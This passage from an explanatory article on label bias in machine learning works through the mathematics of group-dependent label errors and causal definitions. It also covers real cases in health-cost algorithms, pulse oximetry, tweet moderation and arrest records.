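where π0 and π1 are the rates for the person's own group. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same formula for errors that depend on class alone. Given enough data, a flexible model that can tell which group a person belongs to will learn this quantity instead of η.

The formula is a straight line in η. If π0 + π1 is less than one, the line slopes upwards, so the model still ranks people correctly within each group. What can change is the point at which it predicts success. A model that predicts the likelier label does so when the learned probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when

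η > (0.5 − π1) / (1 − π0 − π1)

With a 20% error rate in both directions, the learned probability is 0.6η + 0.2, where η is the true probability. Someone with a true chance of 90% scores 0.74 and someone with a true chance of 10% scores 0.26, but a true chance of 50% still scores 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore selects the same people as before, and this is true for any symmetric error rate below 50%. It is not true for other cutoffs. A hospital that tested every patient with a score above 0.2 would test almost everyone, because even a patient with no chance of having the disease scores 0.2.

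The cutoff moves when label errors are more common in one direction than the other. In the original table of students, the error rates for school-leavers are 10% in both directions, so their cutoff stays at 50%. For mature students, 40% of successes are recorded as failures and 10% of failures as successes, so the cutoff is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. The model would therefore predict failure for a mature student with a 70% chance of success.

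If error rates also depend on individual features, even the ranking can be wrong. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses the same formula with error rates that vary with the features x. For example, one applicant might have a true 80% chance of success, but the records miss half the successes of similar applicants. Another might have a true 60% chance, with only 10% of successes missed. If there are no false positives, they score 0.40 and 0.54, so the weaker applicant ranks higher.

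### When the records miss one group's positives

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study label errors that go in one direction and affect only one group. In their model of labelling bias, each true positive in a disadvantaged group B has a chance ν (nu) of being labelled negative, and every other label is correct. If ν is 30%, the true chance group B members need for a positive prediction rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. Members of group B with a true chance between 50% and 71% then get a negative prediction, while members of group A with the same chance get a positive one. If ν is 50%, group B's cutoff reaches 100%.

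The change is more sudden in the paper because people have only two levels of true probability of being positive. The best possible classifier divides each group into likely positives and likely negatives, and it is wrong about the same share of each, written here as e (η in the paper). A likely positive therefore has a true chance of 1 − e of being positive. With ν at 30% and e at 10%, 63% of group B's likely positives have a positive label, and ordinary training finds the right rule. With e at 30%, only 49% do, so the rule with the fewest errors on the recorded labels rejects everyone in group B.

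Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can repair this. "Equal opportunity" requires a model to have the same true positive rate (the share of positives it identifies) in every group. If the two groups have equal base rates and the best classifier is equally accurate for both, the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint on the biased labels is also the best classifier for the true labels. This holds for any ν below 100% if group B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and e is below a third. Under the constraint, a model that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in the larger group A, which would lower accuracy too much.

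Whether the repair works depends on the direction of the errors. In this model, everyone with a positive label is truly positive, and group B's labelled positives are a random sample of its true positives, so the true positive rate measured on the biased labels is correct. If the errors run both ways, some people with positive labels are truly negative. At a base rate of 50% and an error rate of 30%, a perfect model would identify only 70% of the group's labelled positives, against 100% in a group with correct labels, so the constraint would rule out the perfect model.

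Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, tested this case on the Adult census data. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions, left men's labels unchanged, and trained one model with the constraint and one without. Measured against the original labels, the constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. An auditor therefore needs to know more than that one group's labels are worse before choosing this remedy.

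### A hard case for "non-random"

The example of the clerk who swaps 5% of school-leavers' results and 25% of mature students' results tests the claim that label bias is non-random. Within each group, chance alone determines which labels are wrong, and either result is equally likely to be swapped. For a student with true chance η, the learned probability is 0.9η + 0.05 among school-leavers and 0.5η + 0.25 among mature students. A true chance of 90% therefore gives a score of 0.86 in the first group and 0.70 in the second.

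These labels are still biased, like those in Li and colleagues' census example, where chance also determined which individuals were affected. The difference between 5% and 25% comes from how the university produces its labels.

Such errors are harmless if the model is sufficiently flexible and decisions are made at a score of exactly 0.5, since both groups keep that cutoff. At other scores, the cutoff determines which group loses, because mature students' scores can only lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If a scholarship required a score of 0.8, no mature student could qualify, whereas a school-leaver would need a true chance of about 83%. If the university instead offered a place to everyone with a score above 0.2, it would accept every mature student but turn away school-leavers with a true chance below about 17%.

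The objection also fails if the model is too simple to fit both groups well. Uniform random flips are fairly benign because, on average, they preserve the order of candidate rules from best to worst, as Diochnos explains. If a share π of all labels flips, a rule with a true error rate of R disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of π + (1 − 2π)R, so the rule with the lowest R also has the lowest disagreement.

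That guarantee no longer holds when the flip rate differs between groups. Each percentage point of true error adds 0.9 points of disagreement with the recorded labels among school-leavers but only 0.5 among mature students. Suppose the groups are equally large and the university is choosing between two rules. The first is wrong for 10% of school-leavers and 20% of mature students, and the second for 18% and 10%. The second is better overall, with an error rate of 14% against 15%, but it disagrees with 25.6% of the recorded labels, compared with 24.5% for the first. Training would select the first rule, which is worse for mature students, because errors about the group with poorer labels add less to the measured disagreement.

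### When equal calibration survives

The 5% and 25% error rates also make the same score mean different things in the two groups. If 70% of the people with a certain score in each group have a positive label, the true share is 72% among school-leavers and 90% among mature students. The calibration theorem of Zhang and colleagues splits a group's departure from equal calibration into two terms. The first depends on how far the group's recorded outcomes at each score differ from those of the whole population, and the second on how far its transition matrix differs from the overall matrix. If the scores are equally calibrated against the recorded labels, the first term is zero, and any remaining departure comes from the difference in error rates.

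With two possible labels, the reason is visible from the formula for the cutoff. If q is the share of people at a given score who have a positive label, the share who are truly positive is

p = (q − π1) / (1 − π0 − π1)

When all groups have the same π0 and π1, the same q gives the same p in each group, so calibration remains equal across groups. The scores can still be wrong. With a 20% error rate in both directions, a score of 0.74 corresponds to a 90% chance in every group. A single correction fixes the scores for everyone, and it can be applied without knowing who belongs to which group.

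When the error rates differ, the groups have different lines relating q to p. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one score can have the same meaning in both groups. Such crossings are the special cases in which the theorem allows the differences to cancel. With the 5% and 25% rates, the lines cross at 0.5. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would avoid the problem, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish between people.

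The theorem requires that errors depend only on class and group, and that each group's labels carry some information about the truth (π0 + π1 ≠ 1). To test the effect on real features, Zhang and colleagues added class-specific errors to one racial group's labels in a dataset of 1.4 million income records. They measured calibration by the average difference between a group's true outcomes and everyone's at a given score. After ordinary training on the altered labels, this difference was 0.040, compared with 0.003 for a model trained on the original labels. On the smaller Adult dataset, with errors added for one gender, the figures were 0.029 and 0.013.

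### Systematic error without groups

In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show that whether a model should use every available feature depends on the kind of label error. The usual advice is to use them all, since a useless feature does no harm. The paper counts any systematic error in the outcome as label bias.

Suppose the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of all the features. Given enough data, adding a feature to a model that predicts the recorded outcome then never increases the model's average squared error on the true outcome. This holds even if the errors mostly run in one direction and so don't average to zero, as long as they affect everyone alike. The proof covers numerical outcomes, but the conclusion also holds for yes-or-no labels whose errors depend only on the true class,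 provided the error rates π0 and π1 add up to less than one, because the learned probability then rises in a straight line with the true one.

If label error is related to a feature, including that feature can make predictions worse. In the paper's main example, the true outcome is criminal behaviour and the recorded one is arrest, which depends on both behaviour and how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are less likely than the other to offend in future, but they may be more likely to be arrested. In that case, a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrest will raise their score when it should lower it.

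The researchers model this with a small set of linear equations, with every variable scaled to a variance of one. When neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, each model's error can be calculated from their equations and settings. Adding neighbourhood to a model that uses past arrests lowers the mean squared error in predicting future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises the error in predicting future behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14. Predicting the average behaviour for everyone would give a lower error of 1.00.

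When a model's prediction is linear in an extra feature, the feature should be left out if its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs, holding the other features fixed. The first correlation can be estimated from the data, but the second usually has to be assumed.

Their arrest study shows how much depends on that assumption. It used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019, in which the person arrested was Black or non-Hispanic white. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. No record of actual reoffending existed, so the researchers simulated it with this formula:

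log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. ρ (rho) is the assumed link between district and offending, and it ranges from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of reoffending is 43% outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The simpler model did better when ρ was negative, and the other did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The study therefore can't settle whether a court should use location, because the answer depends on ρ, which arrest records don't contain.

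In their health study, the data did include a more direct measure of the target, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The patient records were synthetic, generated to reproduce the patterns in real ones. Two models predicted future medical costs in order to choose patients for a programme of extra care. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer features found more of the high-need patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Because it left out costs and demographics together, we can't tell from this comparison which omission helped more.

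This broader use of the term includes cases that the group-based definition leaves out. Police might miss more offences in some neighbourhoods than in others, while two racial groups are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way and have the same offending patterns in each. Arrest would then be a systematically flawed measure of offending, but not biased between the two groups. A model trained on arrests could still treat residents of heavily policed areas unfairly. The group-based definition would cover this problem if the groups compared were neighbourhoods.

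### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

The calculations of cutoffs assumed that the model could work out each person's group, from a recorded field or from other features. Often it can do so only partly. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, examine what happens then. The chance of a positive label for an image x is a weighted average over groups:

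P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = Σ P(Ỹ = 1 | x, g) × P(g | x)

If the patient's group can be identified from the image, P(g | x) is close to one for that group, and the model learns that group's labels, including their errors. When the image contains no information about group, the model learns the same blend of the groups' labels for everyone.

Suppose the records miss 25% of one group's positives. If the model can separate the groups, the cutoff for that group, meaning the true probability above which the model predicts a positive, rises from 50% to 67% (0.5 ÷ 0.75), while the other group's stays at 50%. If the model can't separate them, and the groups are equally large with equal base rates, it learns from labels that miss 12.5% of all positives, so everyone's cutoff is 57%. If the mislabelled group is a tenth of the population, the shared cutoff is 51%. A shared cutoff harms the mislabelled group less,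 but it also harms people whose labels were right.

Jones and colleagues tested this on skin images, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, with groups defined by sex, age, race or skin type. Across the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, a model's AUC for identifying a patient's group ranged from 0.64 (sex in one set of retinal photographs) to 0.99 (sex in one set of chest X-rays). For each combination, they changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all twenty on the original labels.

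For the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group but mostly not for the other. According to the paper, comparisons between groups may miss label bias when a model can't separate the groups, because any harm is then spread evenly.

However, all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all five below it were images of skin or the retina, so the difference in harm could partly reflect the type of image, the disease or the size of the dataset.

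Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by keeping the images and the task the same. They trained models to tell dense from less dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images either by scanner maker, which a model could identify perfectly, or at random into three sets, which it could not tell apart. This isolates the effect of separability, although the groups are not social groups. In one group at a time, the researchers took 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories and relabelled all their images as "not dense". They then set each model's cutoff so that it would classify 10% of the negatives in a separate validation set as positive.

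With correct validation labels, the true positive rate stayed at about 91% in all three random groups when one of them had label errors. Errors in the images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up under 3% of the total, lowered the rate for those images from 92% to 75% and left the rates for the other images nearly unchanged. The contrast supports Jones and colleagues' explanation, since the type of image was the same throughout.

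Errors had a different effect in the largest group, the images from Hologic scanners, which made up 89% of the total. Mislabelling this group lowered its true positive rate only from 91.5% to 89.8% when the validation labels were correct, but to 51.8% when they contained the same errors as the training labels.

A rough calculation shows that most of this collapse came from choosing the cutoff with biased labels. The model itself had still learned to rank the images well. The relabelled images made up about 21% of the Hologic images labelled "not dense", so a model that correctly recognised them as dense would appear to have a false positive rate of about 21%, twice the permitted 10%. Meeting that limit meant raising the cutoff until about half of the relabelled images fell below it, along with a similar share of the correctly labelled images in the same category. Even a model that ranked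 every image perfectly would then have a true positive rate of about 53%.

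## Three sources of label bias, with real cases

In 2022, Li and colleagues distinguished three sources of label bias. A construct gap arises when the label measures a different concept from the one the model should predict. Label measurement bias arises when the label measures the right concept, but less accurately for some groups. Human labelling bias arises when the people who assign the labels systematically disfavour a group.

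A construct gap is label bias only if it differs between groups, so each case requires checking whether Ỹ still depends on G once Y* is fixed. This check requires some independent evidence about Y*, which is scarce. In 2025, Li and colleagues noted that few datasets contain observed labels, gold-standard labels and people's groups together.

| Case | Ỹ | Y* | G | Evidence about Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
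| Choosing patients for extra care | Medical costs in a year | Health needs | Race | Diagnoses and test results in medical records |
| Monitoring oxygen | Pulse oximeter reading | Oxygen saturation of arterial blood | Race or skin tone | Laboratory analysis of a blood sample |
| Moderating tweets | A crowd worker's verdict that a tweet is offensive | Whether the tweet is offensive in context | Dialect of the tweet | Verdicts from workers with instructions to consider context |
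| Predicting reoffending | Rearrest | A new offence | Race or neighbourhood | Surveys, observation and crime reports, for some offences |

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. It uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol their patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

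The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Insurance claims gave them the costs, and linked medical records gave them diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. This link made the comparison with Y* possible. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. If average costs differ at the same level of need, so do the distributions of costs, and the labels meet the general condition for label bias. (Other researchers have since reanalysed the data with causal graphs.)

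All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. They also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but the extra spending did not match the extra illness. An auditor who compared only the recorded costs might have wrongly concluded that the cost label favoured Black patients.

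The study's best-known figures describe the algorithm's scores, not the labels. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. But patients with similar scores later had similar costs, whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. As with the hundred invented students, the scores were close to equally calibrated across groups against the recorded labels, but far from equally calibrated against the target.

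To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A further experiment tied the problem to the choice of label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, in the same way, and changed only what each one predicted:

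| Label used for training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who looked only at overall predictive performance would have had little reason to suspect the cost label.

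The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it depends on diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If unrecorded illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than $1,801. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they supported the main result. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney disease and anaemia. However, these measurements exist only for patients who attended a clinic.

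### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. A laboratory can measure the same quantity directly in blood from an artery. The oximeter reading is therefore an estimate of the target itself, and any systematic difference between the two is measurement error. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to adjust a ventilator from oximeter readings. If the readings are too high for Black patients, the model may adjust their ventilators late.

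Their evidence is a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, who compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. Among University of Michigan patients with an apparently acceptable reading of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 88 of 749 cases for Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 for White patients (3.6%). In a second dataset, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. These results are commonly summarized as showing that oximeters miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients.

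That summary is slightly off. The study measured how often people with a given reading had the condition, whereas a missed-positive rate is the share of people with the condition whose reading misses it. The study's figure depends on the base rate as well as on the device's accuracy, so it could differ between groups even if the device worked equally well for both.

The same study also found that the oximeter's AUC for detecting a saturation below 88% was 0.84 among Black patients and 0.89 among White patients. A difference in base rates alone would not produce this gap, because AUC compares readings from patients who have low oxygen with readings from patients who don't.

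Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) report the error rates in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had provided for Covid patients to use at home. The 903 participants were in intensive care, where staff routinely take arterial blood, so the researchers had 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results. They also measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, because race is only a proxy for skin tone, which affects the oximeter's light.

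At the same true saturation, all five oximeter models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Even this small difference matters because many patients are close to the cutoff for seeking help. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed a reassuring figure above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

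If "low oxygen" is the positive label, darker-skinned patients therefore have a higher missed-positive rate and a lower false-positive label rate, so the labels are biased under the error-rate formula. These two differences run in opposite directions, much as in the invented example where the agreement rates came out equal. All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so the extra upward shift on dark skin made low readings less accurate and high readings more accurate. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across skin tones in overall accuracy, which they measured by root mean square error, a measure that ignores the direction of errors.

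The international standard for pulse oximeters relies on that one measure, requires readings from only ten people, and sets no condition on their skin tone. A device can therefore meet the standard even if it misses low oxygen several times as often in one group as in another.

Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the bias, though not on its size. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found the same problem outside intensive care. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found undetected low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black patients and 5.8% for White patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports a narrower gap for infants, 9.2% against 7.7%, and notes a study that did not fit the pattern. Two earlier clinical studies, with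 about 400 patients each, judged skin tone by eye or other subjective means. One found more overestimation in darker skin, and the other found no effect.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out that the 2020 study pooled devices from many manufacturers, so its threefold difference may not describe any particular device. The five models in the English results did differ greatly, but all were biased in the same direction. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* also found direct evidence of the mechanism in experiments on live pigs: pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

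*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that undetected low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on clinical consequences was too limited to establish how much harm results.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that would require much more testing, on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, and would limit how much a device's average error may vary by skin tone. Martin and colleagues doubt that the limit is strict enough. In the range of saturations they studied, the limit would allow average error to differ by 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found in devices with very unequal missed-positive rates.

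Manufacturers are advertising improvements. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that the new sensor is accurate to 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This figure is again a root mean square error, so it doesn't show whether the sensor misses low oxygen equally often in each group.

### Tweets in African American English

Social media companies train models to detect offensive posts, usually on posts that crowd workers have labelled. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues examined several widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that tweets that appeared to be in African American English (AAE) were more likely than others to be labelled offensive. Models trained on these collections labelled AAE tweets as offensive up to twice as often as others. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence of human labelling bias.

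A likely reason is that African American communities have reclaimed some derogatory words, which remain offensive when outsiders use them. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may react to the word and miss its meaning. AAE tweets would then have a higher false-positive label rate.

The association doesn't prove this, because a gap in labels could reflect a real difference in base rates. Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem by comparing different judgements of the same kind of tweet. When they told workers that a tweet was probably in AAE, the workers were less likely to call it offensive, so the labels depend on what workers know about the speaker. This is evidence of bias if the better-informed verdict is closer to Y*, which seems reasonable, although people dispute what counts as offensive.

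Li and colleagues tried to make the comparison with Y* explicit. They used 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers had relabeled, with about ten new labels per tweet. Their gold standard was the tweets' original labels, from a collection by Davidson and colleagues. Each original label was the majority vote of at least three workers, who had been told to judge a tweet by its context and not by the presence of particular words. For each tweet, Li and colleagues then chose as Ỹ the new label from the worker who, among those who had relabeled it, had the largest accuracy gap against AAE.

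The researchers chose these labels as a deliberate worst case to show their effect on a model, so the experiment can't measure how biased crowd workers usually are. As they trained the model on more of these labels, its accuracy on AAE tweets and its accuracy on other tweets appeared to converge when tested against Ỹ. When tested against the gold standard, the model was less accurate on AAE tweets, and the gap grew. The model also appeared to handle AAE better than the other tweets when tested against Ỹ, so a company using those results to decide which group needed extra data would have chosen the wrong one.

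The gold standard may also be biased, because the Davidson collection was one of those where Sap and colleagues had found the association between AAE and "offensive" labels. If its labels are also too harsh on AAE, the experiment compares very biased labels with less biased ones. This is the weakest gold standard in the table, and no equivalent of a blood test is available to replace it.

Labellers can also be too lenient. According to Davani and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, hate speech against LGBTQ people is more likely to be wrongly labelled harmless. Here G is the group that a post attacks, rather than the writer's dialect as in the AAE case. If a company made its labellers stricter across the board, it would expose fewer people to abuse but remove more harmless posts. Making them more lenient would do the reverse.

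### Arrest in place of offending

The three sources often occur together. If an employer uses past promotions as a label for skill, for example, there is a construct gap, because promotion and skill are different things, and a risk of human labelling bias, because managers decide whom to promote. (Hiring audits can expose similar biases in recruitment.)

Arrest labels may involve all three sources of bias. An arrest is an action by the police, so it is a different concept from the suspect's offence. If we treat arrest as an instrument for detecting offences, it works better in heavily patrolled areas than elsewhere. Officers also use their judgement about whom to stop and arrest, as crowd workers do when they label tweets.

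There is no general measure of true offending to compare with arrests, since unreported offences do not appear in official records. For some offences, though, researchers have found other evidence, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* cites two examples. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and first-hand observation to estimate the racial make-up of people delivering drugs. They found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did, because of where police concentrated their resources. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that some neighbourhoods got more speeding tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

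The Seattle labels are biased under the error-rate formula, but they miss a smaller share of the Black people who deliver drugs than of the White people who do. The labels are better for Black people in that narrow sense. Black people are still worse off, because a model trained on these arrests would rate them as higher risk than White people who deliver drugs just as often.

For violent crime, the pattern is less uniform. Fogliato and colleagues, in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), studied violent offences that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The size and direction of the racial gap in the chance of arrest depended on the characteristics of the crime, and the likelihood of arrest also varied widely by place and type of offence. Their data covered only crimes known to the police, so racial differences in which crimes get reported could add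 to these gaps or offset them.

A single correction for "racial bias in arrests" would therefore be wrong for many offences, and could increase the bias for offences where the gap is reversed. Combining all offences into one label, "any rearrest", has a similar drawback, because the overall bias then depends on the mix of offences each group commits.

It can be hard to tell how much each source contributes, even with good data. Suppose police learn of 50% of the offences by one group and make an arrest for 40% of those, so 20% of offences lead to an arrest. For a second group the figures are 60% and 50%, so 30% of offences lead to an arrest. With data on offences and arrests alone, we would see only the 20% and 30%, which many other combinations of the two rates could produce.

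Even all four figures would not give a single way to split the gap between detection and officers' decisions, because the two rates are multiplied and the split depends on which one we change first. If we start by raising the first group's detection rate to 60%, its overall rate goes from 20% to 24%, which suggests that detection accounts for 4 of the 10 points and officers' decisions for 6. If we change the decisions first, the overall rate goes from 20% to 25%, and each source accounts for 5 points.

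Guerdan and colleagues describe complications that the three-source classification leaves out. A dataset contains only the outcome that followed the decision someone made. Courts, for instance, can observe whether defendants reoffend on release only for those they release. A decision can also affect the label and the target differently, as when a care programme raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health. Obermeyer and colleagues had to test for this, and ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

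### Matching the repair to the source

The obvious repair for pulse oximeters is a better instrument. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) compared a laser oximeter with conventional ones and reported that the laser device removed the effect of pigment. The clinical test involved only 18 people, and several of the researchers worked for a company that develops such devices, so the result needs confirmation. Medtronic, another manufacturer, has FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. If such devices work, a hospital can keep the same label and record it more accurately.

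In the health-cost case, the remedy was to predict something other than cost alone. More accurate measurement would not have helped, because insurers already record costs well, and even perfect billing data would show Black patients costing less than equally ill White patients. After the study, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, features and training method.

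Reducing human labelling bias calls for changing who labels the data, what they know and what they are asked to judge. Hiring more labellers can make the labels worse when they share a bias, because majority voting removes errors that differ from worker to worker but reinforces an error that most of them are likely to make. Suppose each worker independently has a 60% chance of calling a certain harmless tweet offensive. A majority of three workers would get it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75% of the time.

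When several sources combine, fixing one may leave the others in place. Speed cameras on every road would largely remove the differences between neighbourhoods in how well speeding is detected. But if a court used arrests to predict violence, the label would still record what the police did.

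## Causal versions of the definition

The formulas for label bias compare error rates between groups. They don't show what caused a difference or whether anyone intended it. Li and colleagues note that the bias can have several causes.

Suppose two hospitals diagnose the same disease. The first misses 10% of cases and the second misses 30%, whatever the patient's group, and neither diagnoses the disease in anyone who doesn't have it. Of the people in group A who have the disease, 80% attend the first hospital and 20% the second. In group B, 20% attend the first and 80% the second. The missed-positive rate is 14% in group A (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%) and 26% in group B (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%). The combined records contain label bias even though neither hospital's own records do.

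### Which comparison a user needs

Both verdicts are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. A health authority deciding how to spend money needs the rates for each hospital, because the gap between the groups would disappear if the second hospital became as good as the first. Teaching the second hospital's doctors not to discriminate against group B would not reduce the gap.

A developer who trains a model on the combined records has to deal with the gap whatever its cause. If the model can identify a patient's group but not the hospital, and the hospital is otherwise unrelated to the features, the true probability needed for a positive prediction rises from 50% to 58% in group A and 68% in group B. If the hospital is a feature, the cutoffs for both groups are 56% at the first hospital and 71% at the second. Removing group from the features would not change these cutoffs,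 and most of group B would still face the higher one.

Someone investigating whether doctors treat the groups differently needs to compare the groups within each hospital. If there is no difference, the doctors are cleared, but the health system may still be at fault, because group B may have had little choice of hospital. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls a variable a "redlining variable" if it depends on a person's group and has almost the same effect on decisions as the group itself. Its test is whether the outcome would change if we set that variable to a different value for everyone. Sending the same patients to the first hospital instead of the second would cut missed cases from 30% to 10%, so hospital, as a variable, fails the test. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) likewise separates discrimination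 by a clinician from bias due to unequal access to healthcare.

Combined figures can also hide discrimination. Suppose the first hospital misses 5% of group A's cases and 15% of group B's, and the second misses 25% and 35%. If a quarter of group A's cases and three quarters of group B's go to the first hospital, the overall missed-positive rate is 20% in both groups. There is then no label bias between the groups by the basic definition, although each hospital misses a larger share of group B's cases.

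### Tracing the paths from group to label

A causal graph is a way of keeping these possibilities apart. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first would change the second for at least one person, other than by way of a third variable in the graph. The arrows never form a loop. For the original pair of hospitals, the graph is

G → hospital → Ỹ ← Y*

Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. Holding the hospital fixed closes the path from G to Ỹ, which is why the bias disappears within each hospital. If the disease were also more common in one group, there would be another path, G → Y* → Ỹ. Calculating the missed-positive rate only among people who have the disease closes this path. In a graph like this, label bias is the association between group and label along paths that avoid Y*.

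The intermediate step is often a decision about whom to examine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies medical records in which a diagnosis depends on a test and untested patients count as negative. If doctors test 90% of the men who have a disease and 70% of the women who have it, 10% of those men and 30% of those women are wrongly recorded as negative, even if the test is flawless.

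Unfairness can also affect the construct itself, and the labels may then be accurate. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a bank that decides who gets a loan and sets the interest rate on each one. If it charges one group more, that group will probably default more often. If the records of default are correct for everyone, a model that predicts default at the rates charged has unbiased labels, even though the bank helped to create the difference between the groups.

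Faulty features are also a separate problem from label bias. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates it for women who took maternity leave. Here the causal path runs from the group to a recorded feature, and the labels may be accurate.

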